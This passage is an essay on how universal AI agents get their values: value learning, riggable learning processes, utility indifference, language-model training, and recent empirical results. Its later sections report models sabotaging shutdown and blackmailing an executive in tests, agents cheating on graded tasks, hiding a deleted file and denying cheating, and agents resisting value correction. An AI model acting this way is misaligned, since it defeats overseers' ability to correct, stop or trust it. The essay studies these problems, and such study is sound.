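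The last theorem improves on Hibbard's proof, which assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The realistic agent makes only harmless changes however it breaks ties, provided it knows what its modifications will do. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to show false victories, since this changes its percepts and not its utility function.

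A serious drawback of realistic agents is that if the designers made a mistake in the first utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent learns by replacing one utility function with the next, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

Dewey's drone avoids this second problem because the averaged utility function it maximises never changes. Looking at the calendar changes the probabilities of the two destinations, but the rule for changing them is already part of that function. So the drone has no reason to remove the rule, and the fixed standard that seemed to undermine value learning gives it a reason to keep learning.

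### Improvements by the agent's own standard

An agent may welcome some changes to its values even though it judges them by its current values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under quite general conditions, an agent should expect to gain if, before acting, it works out more precisely what it already cares about.

In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, each sees only two options, sharing the orange or fighting over it, and values them equally. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, while the baker wants the rind for his pastries.

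Suppose both options are initially worth 0 to the arborist. She then learns that sharing has two versions, worth 1 to her if she gets the part with the seeds and −1 if she gets the rind. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 0, so her earlier estimate was consistent with her later ones. But she can now propose the version worth 1. The baker prefers the same division, so both gain from what looked like a pure conflict.

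Here "better" has a clear meaning without an outside judge. Before she reflects, the arborist expects finer distinctions to let her choose better, but she doesn't expect her preferences to shift in any particular direction.

However, the theorem covers only refinements of commitments the agent already endorses. The arborist can work out by reflection which part of the orange she wants, but reflection gives an agent that cares only about winning at chess no reason to start caring about people. If the designers got the first value function badly wrong, refinement will make it more precise without correcting it.

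### Cake or death

Even an agent built to learn its values may try to influence what it learns. Armstrong illustrates this with the choice between cake and death from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it is equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death scores 1 if it is the right thing to produce. The agent can ask its programmer which is right before it acts.

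If the agent doesn't ask, causing three deaths has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and baking a cake has an expected score of 0.5. If it asks, it doesn't know what the answer will be, but it will then do whatever is right, for an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it chooses to ask.

Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking will lead to one cake and a score of 1. Not asking still scores 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids the question and causes three deaths, even though it knows the programmer would have said "cake". If the choice were between baking three cakes and causing one death, the agent would be eager to ask, and would even give up some utility to hear that answer.

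| How the agent values the options | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By the values it will have, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have, answer known to be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its present values, answer unknown | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row shows a simpler mistake. An agent that judges its later actions by its present, evenly split values avoids asking even when it has no idea what the answer will be. Armstrong says that Dewey's paper mixes this faulty version of the formula with the correct one. (This doesn't conflict with the advice to judge the future by one's present utility function, because in the correct version that function already includes how the probabilities will change.)

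To prevent the steering in the middle row, Armstrong requires that no action change the expected probability of any utility function. If $C(u)$ is the claim that the utility function $u$ is correct, then for every $u$ and every action $a$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big] = P(C(u))$$

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent that expects to hear "cake" violates it, because asking is certain to raise the agent's probability that cake is right from 0.5 to 1. If it satisfied the condition, it would already be sure that cake is right and would bake one whether or not it asked.

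But this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will find out which before it acts. It expects the programmer to say that the right thing to make is whichever is harder. If it asks, it will make one of the harder thing and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected score of 1.5. So it avoids asking, even though the expected probability that cake is right is 0.5 either way.

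The condition must therefore also hold given any fact $h$, such as which option is easier:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big] = P(C(u)\mid h)$$

An agent that meets this stronger condition gains nothing by avoiding the question, because it would already conclude that deaths are wrong when it learned that they are easy to cause. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent in general and acknowledges that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

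### Does probability theory prevent steering?

Dewey suggested in a footnote that an agent that obeys probability theory can't steer its values like this. The agent in the perilous environment couldn't plan to become less afraid, because the average of its possible later beliefs was the belief it started with. Beliefs about the right utility function should behave the same way.

They do if the agent is learning about something that its own actions can't change. But a designer can assign a valid probability to every utility function after every history without meeting this requirement. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent what career to aim for. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking turns out to be the goal, and being a doctor brings 1 if medicine does. Under the child's learning rule,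 the answer from whichever parent it asks determines the goal.

| What the child knows about the parents | What it can do |
|---|---|
| They agree, but it doesn't know on which career | only find out the answer |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | change the result by choosing a parent, but not the average result |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | pick its own goal by choosing a parent |

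Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process uninfluenceable in the first case, because the environment alone determines the right reward function. In the second case it is influenceable but "unriggable", meaning that no policy changes the expected reward function. In the third case it is riggable, even though the child breaks no law of probability when it correctly predicts both answers and then asks its mother.

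A riggable process can lead an agent to choices that are worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother reduces the value the child gets by 1, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have been better for both a future banker and a future doctor.

Unriggable processes have problems too. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal and be rewarded if the other side wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a White win or a Black win, so the average doesn't change. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

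Dewey's footnote therefore holds only for some rules of evidence. If a rule lets the agent's actions determine what is right, the agent can't make up for that by reasoning carefully.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child as a robot on a small grid, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them and went straight to the money. It expected a reward of 4.9 because it was still unsure of its goal, but by the parents' standard it got −0.1. An agent that used the answer its mother would have given under a fixed default policy went to the stethoscope and got 0.9.

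This second agent uses a general remedy. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write on a note in an hour can write the number itself. If designers instead tell it to maximise the reward that person would have written had they never turned the agent on, it still has to estimate that number, but it has no reason to forge the note or influence what the person writes.

### How much has to be settled in advance?

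Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, designers have to settle much of the process "rigorously in advance", including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They then face the same difficulty of defining things for an agent that knows nothing yet. The learning rule may still be easier to write than the values, but making it safe from manipulation leaves designers less freedom to correct it later.

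Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an agent that lets people replace its values while it is running. When it receives a signal to change from utility function $u$ to $v$, its new utility becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{change}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no change})$$

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps $u$ and 3 if a signal changes its value function to $v$. After the change, it subtracts 3 and adds 10, so it expects 10 in either case. It therefore has no reason to block the signal or to bring it about. The people who send the signal decide what counts as better, and they can decide after seeing how the agent behaves. But the designers still have to specify in advance which signals are legitimate.

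Indifference also has drawbacks. The agent has no particular reason to protect the equipment that receives the signal, and it might build other agents without that equipment. It also acts as if its present values would last forever. If its goal today is to make paperclips, and it knows that its goal tomorrow will be to protect a forest, it will cut down the forest today for one extra paperclip.

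## What follows for the design of universal agents?

Anyone who builds a universal agent has to decide when to write its value function, where the information it needs will come from, and whether the function may change afterwards. A designer who writes the function before the agent's first step can't refer to concepts the agent has yet to learn. One who waits has to give the agent something else to do in the meantime, as Hibbard did with his training period. The missing information can come from the designer, from selection among many agents, or from teachers. If the function can change, people can correct it, but the agent may also influence the change.

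### Four ways to build a care robot

Suppose a robot has to look after John Smith, the patient in Hibbard's example, in a hospital its designer has never seen.

With a fixed reward, a nurse presses a button to reward the robot whenever Smith is doing well. The robot doesn't need a concept of health, but it learns to pursue the reward rather than Smith's health. The design is also useful only where somebody competent controls the button.

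With Hibbard's fixed utility function over a learned model, the robot looks in its model for something that fits the designer's description of Smith, and it has no goal if nothing fits.

A heavily biased robot starts out knowing roughly what bodies, people and speech are, and has built-in dislikes, such as standing at edges. Its designer can use these concepts from the start, so the robot can behave sensibly on its first day. In a very unusual world, these dislikes may be useless or harmful.

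A robot that learns its values starts out unsure what Smith wants and treats his words and actions as evidence. It may discover that he hates the hospital's tea, a preference no designer would have thought to specify. But it needs people whose behaviour is informative about what they want, and its rule for interpreting that behaviour stays fixed.

| Design | When the designer writes the goal | Who supplies the missing information | Can the goal change? | Where the design stops working |
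|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | before any experience | whoever gives the rewards | no | where nobody gives suitable rewards |
| Fixed utility over a learned model | description before, match with the model afterwards | the designer | only the match | where nothing fits the description |
| Heavy built-in bias | before any experience | the designer or selection | if the designer allows it | where the built-in values don't suit the world |
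| Learned values | rule of evidence before, values afterwards | teachers and other people | yes, but not the rule | where there is nobody suitable to learn from |

All four robots can keep beliefs that cover every computable environment, but they give up a goal that works in all of them. The fixed reward looks the most universal because any environment can send a number, but in most environments that number is unrelated to John Smith.

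Designers would probably have to combine these approaches. For example, a value learner needs some bias to recognise a complaint, and a heavily biased robot still has to find out what a particular patient likes.

### A bias that excludes no model

Potapov and colleagues wanted a very large bias, partly because an unbiased agent would need too many actions in the real world to learn what it needs, however fast its computer was. They required the bias to shift the universal prior without restricting the set of models.

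A simple way to meet this condition is to average two priors. Let $w(\nu)$ be the weight that the universal prior gives to an environment $\nu$, and $b(\nu)$ the weight given by somebody who knows a lot about our world. The biased agent starts with

$$w'(\nu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w(\nu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b(\nu)$$

Every environment keeps at least half of its original weight. Halving a weight is like adding one bit to the environment's description, so it raises Solomonoff's bound on the agent's total squared error by only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. The possible gain is much larger. If the true world's original weight was $2^{-1000}$ and the designer's prior gives it $2^{-20}$, the bound falls from about 693 to 15.

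An environment that starts with a weight of zero, however, keeps that weight whatever the agent observes, because Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them. For example, an agent whose designer ruled out worlds with magnets would mispredict compass needles forever.

This makes the 2012 condition good for prediction, but it gives much less protection to an agent that acts. If the agent jumps off a deadly cliff because its bias made the cliff look harmless, it doesn't help that the right hypothesis still had some weight.

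### What a society can pass on

Some of the most useful bias concerns other people. Potapov and colleagues point out that learning how other agents behave from scratch would take an enormous amount of interaction and computation, because those agents are so complex. Potapov and colleagues would therefore build in some understanding of other minds and an expectation that others communicate. Agents can pass on parts of their models, rules of behaviour and even value functions, which a society accumulates as science and ethics.

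Such a bias can help a robot recognize a danger without testing it. Suppose a robot thinks that an electric fence has a 1% chance of being deadly, then sees a sign with a skull on it. If the robot is biased to expect such signs on 90% of deadly fences and 1% of harmless ones, its estimate rises to about 48%. A robot that treats the sign as a meaningless pattern stays at 1%, and might have to touch the fence to learn more. The first robot's designer had to know that people put up signs, but didn't have to know anything about this fence.

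Potapov and colleagues doubted that an unbiased agent would also acquire values from society. They gave no reason, but there is a fairly good one. Suppose the sign instead reads "Please don't frighten the patients". A reward-maximising agent can learn what this means, who wrote it and what happens to those who ignore it. This knowledge improves its forecasts of reward but gives it no reason to care about the patients when nobody is watching.

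A bias towards social learning must therefore help the agent understand people and also specify which messages, and from whom, should change its values. Shifting weights without excluding anything has no direct counterpart in an agent with a single utility function, because choosing one function gives every other a weight of zero. It does have a counterpart in value learners, which give weight to several candidate functions, but they need a rule for what counts as evidence before that weight can shift.

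### An agent that only copies

*Beyond Rewards and Values*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests leaving out the value function. It describes a universal agent that treats its past percepts and actions as a sequence to continue. The agent considers every computable policy, gives more weight to those with short programs that fit the examples so far, and picks one at random according to these weights.

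In the essay's example, people first operate a paperclip-making robot by remote control. They buy wire, respect the law and keep the machine running. The agent learns all of this together, without treating paperclips as a final goal that obeying the law and everything else must serve. Later the agent works alone, and people occasionally judge what it has done and save only the good actions as new examples.

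This agent can begin without anyone defining what paperclips are for. But the essay acknowledges that different policies can fit the same examples. A robot that avoids punishment behaves like one that respects the law until it becomes clever enough to escape the police. Somebody also has to choose the examples. For living things, the essay proposes that evolution has already chosen them, since every action of an animal's ancestors must have been "right" or the animal wouldn't exist. This claim is too strong, because the ancestors of the berry eaters ate the deadly berry ten times and survived only by luck.

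### Models that learn the concepts first

Large language models also begin by learning to continue sequences, predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Wyeth and Hutter note that training on this kind of prediction is now the main way of building the most advanced AI systems, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

The developers then shape what the model does with its knowledge. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the preference model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

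$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If A leads by 3 points, the prediction rises to 95%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also write down principles, such as being honest, and use a model to judge answers by them. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the result.

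These systems are not universal agents, since a network of fixed size can't represent every computable environment. But they acquire concepts before they are given a goal, which reverses the order that made the 2012 problem so hard. Potapov and colleagues imagined a designer writing a goal for an agent with no concepts. By the time anyone tells a language model to keep John Smith healthy, it has been trained on text about patients, illnesses and hospitals. It has also been trained to follow instructions, so the sentence affects what it does instead of being one more percept to predict.

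The claim that a single agent can't foresee death is also weaker here. Human writing describes deaths from falls, poisons and power lines, usually along with what led to them. A language model can learn from these accounts about the step from "alive" to "dead", which no agent finds in its own history. But these accounts show how people die, and text doesn't settle whether a model's own death would be the end of a conversation, the shutdown of one computer or the deletion of every copy.

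Other parts of the argument still hold. Knowing what people mean by health doesn't make a model pursue it, and a preference model still provides a signal that only tends to accompany what people want. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, point out that people usually judge an AI's health advice before anyone has followed it. Raters therefore reward advice that looks good to them, which may not be the advice that works.

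Developers also still set the standard from outside the model. They choose the judges, principles and tests, and can revise them between versions. This makes mistakes easier to correct than in AIXI, but the model doesn't discover better values by itself. Language models are therefore closest to the heavily biased agent that Potapov and colleagues accepted as one solution, although the models' bias comes from billions of pages of text rather than from a programmer.

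### When models resist being switched off

Potapov and colleagues worried about how to make an agent try to survive. Some language models have acted to preserve themselves without anyone asking them to.

In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. In the group's later experiments, the rate reached 97% for one model under some conditions.

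The same year, Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company. A model with access to the company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Researchers have since made such tests part of broader risk assessments. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses escape scenarios to look for "survival-driven behaviors" in agents that might copy themselves.

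Such results have several possible explanations. One is Omohundro's argument that an agent resists being switched off so that it can finish its task. Another is that models imitate what they have read, including many stories about machines that resist being shut down. A model might also suspect that it is being tested and act as it thinks the scenario requires. Or the instructions may conflict, since a model can't fully follow both "solve these problems" and "allow the shutdown".

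Good evidence supports the last explanation for the shutdown experiments. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with a clearer instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini no longer resisted. A model that valued its own survival above everything else would have had little reason to comply just because the instruction was clearer.

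The blackmail is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Playing along with a test doesn't explain it well either, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The scenario left the model few other ways to protect itself, though, so the rates show that models can do this under pressure but don't measure how often they do it in ordinary use.

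None of these experiments shows that a model wants to survive for its own sake, but whether it does may make little difference to someone trying to switch it off.

### Graders that agents still game

A model that understands its task can still pursue the score instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the practical counterpart of the delusion box. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

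In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says an agent cheats when it tampers with whatever scores it, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

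| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The range is enormous, even among models from a single company, so cheating at high rates is not an unavoidable result of training with rewards. But low rates add up. If an agent cheated independently in 0.8% of runs, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be about 55%. (Ordinary work may offer fewer temptations than scenarios written to detect cheating.)

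Cheating is more common in some other tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on five leading models that the British government's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. According to the institute, nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the automated monitor for cheating may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

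The obvious remedy is to add the missing rule to the instructions. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of these passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, so the honest pass rate was only 26.1%.

He then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately. A stricter version of the instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test.

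These results support the old claim that agents make mistakes where the signal and the goal diverge, but the reason has changed. An agent like AIXI would cheat because it ranks futures by reward. Gray Swan's agents may get no reward during the test. They could be following a habit that earlier rewards strengthened, as in Turner's account of training, or taking the score to be what the user wants. The fall from 33.0% to 8.5% suggests that misunderstanding plays some part, but misunderstanding can't fully explain why some models cheated after reading a list of what not to do.

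InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A flaw in one grader can therefore affect a model's behavior in situations the grader never scored.

### Rewards from the world, corrected by users

One response is to use better graders. Richard Sutton, who formulated the reward hypothesis, and David Silver, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose basing rewards on what actually happens and letting users adjust them. They argue that human judges limit what an AI can achieve, because it can't discover a strategy that its judges don't appreciate.

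Their alternative is a "grounded" reward, which measures the consequences of an action. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and approves of it gives an ungrounded one. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor, carbon dioxide measurements for a climate project, and heart rate for a fitness coach.

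Some goals already have an excellent grounded reward. Silver and Sutton mention AlphaProof, a program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more while interacting with a proof system. A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects the rest, so the reward closely matches the goal. The 2012 argument never applied to such goals, or to winning at chess.

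Most goals have no equivalent of a proof checker, so no single measurement is enough. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and returns a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then serves as feedback for improving the combination.

For example, suppose the network starts by giving 1 point per 1,000 steps and 1 point per hour of sleep. A day with 30,000 steps and 4 hours of sleep earns 34 points, while one with 10,000 steps and 8 hours earns 18, so the agent urges the user to go for walks at night. When the exhausted user complains, the network changes the weights to 0.2 points per 1,000 steps and 2 points per hour of sleep. The first day now earns 14 points, and the second still earns 18.

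This approach has the same two levels as Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function, but user satisfaction replaces fitness, and the search happens during the agent's life instead of across many lives. The approach also answers much of the 2012 complaint, because the designer doesn't have to write the detailed goal in advance and the agent isn't stuck with a bad one. Silver and Sutton note that one can still view the user's feedback as a single overall reward function. The regress of standards therefore stops at the user's satisfaction, which an agent could also raise by flattering the user.

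They see the ability to change rewards as a safety advantage. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a new reward function before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, but admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

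*Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that AI needs to learn from real consequences but objects that the proposal neglects learning from others through language. A warning sign, for example, is useful because its readers don't have to experience the consequences themselves. Potapov and colleagues made a similar point about society.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more serious objection in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that people can't correct some plans after an agent has carried them out, such as sending a copy of itself to another computer or editing its reward function. He accepts that people can usually fix a bad reward after seeing what it leads to. For example, when an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by spinning in circles while on fire, its programmers could change the points and train it again.

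Byrnes adds that an agent may not pursue its reward function. Many agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and that estimate can be wrong about anything they haven't tried. For example, a person may avoid an addictive drug that would be very rewarding because their present values count against taking it, so they never experience the reward that could change those values. This may make the delusion box less of a concern, since an agent could fully understand such a device and not want to use it. But it is a problem for a designer who hopes to correct an agent by changing its rewards.

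The objection leaves designers with the same problem that a single agent has with death, which is that they can learn only from failures that leave them able to try again. A long record of successful corrections is therefore little evidence about a failure that would leave them unable to. Silver and Sutton's plan works if signs of concern come early enough and the agent lets people act on them. An agent that judges changes by its present goal has a reason to stop people from doing so, as Everitt and colleagues showed for their realistic agents.

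One of Byrnes's readers made a related argument: if any mistake kills the agent, it can't learn by reinforcement within its lifetime. People manage in such environments because evolution and culture did most of the learning for them, so an AI that cares about the real world may have to inherit that concern from an outside process. Byrnes replied that evolution works partly through reinforcement learning. For example, people evolved an inborn fear of heights because many fell from cliffs, and each person then learns from that fear how to behave near an edge. He says that nobody, including him, knows which inborn drives would make a powerful AI safe, but he guesses that an answer exists because at least some very capable people have good values.
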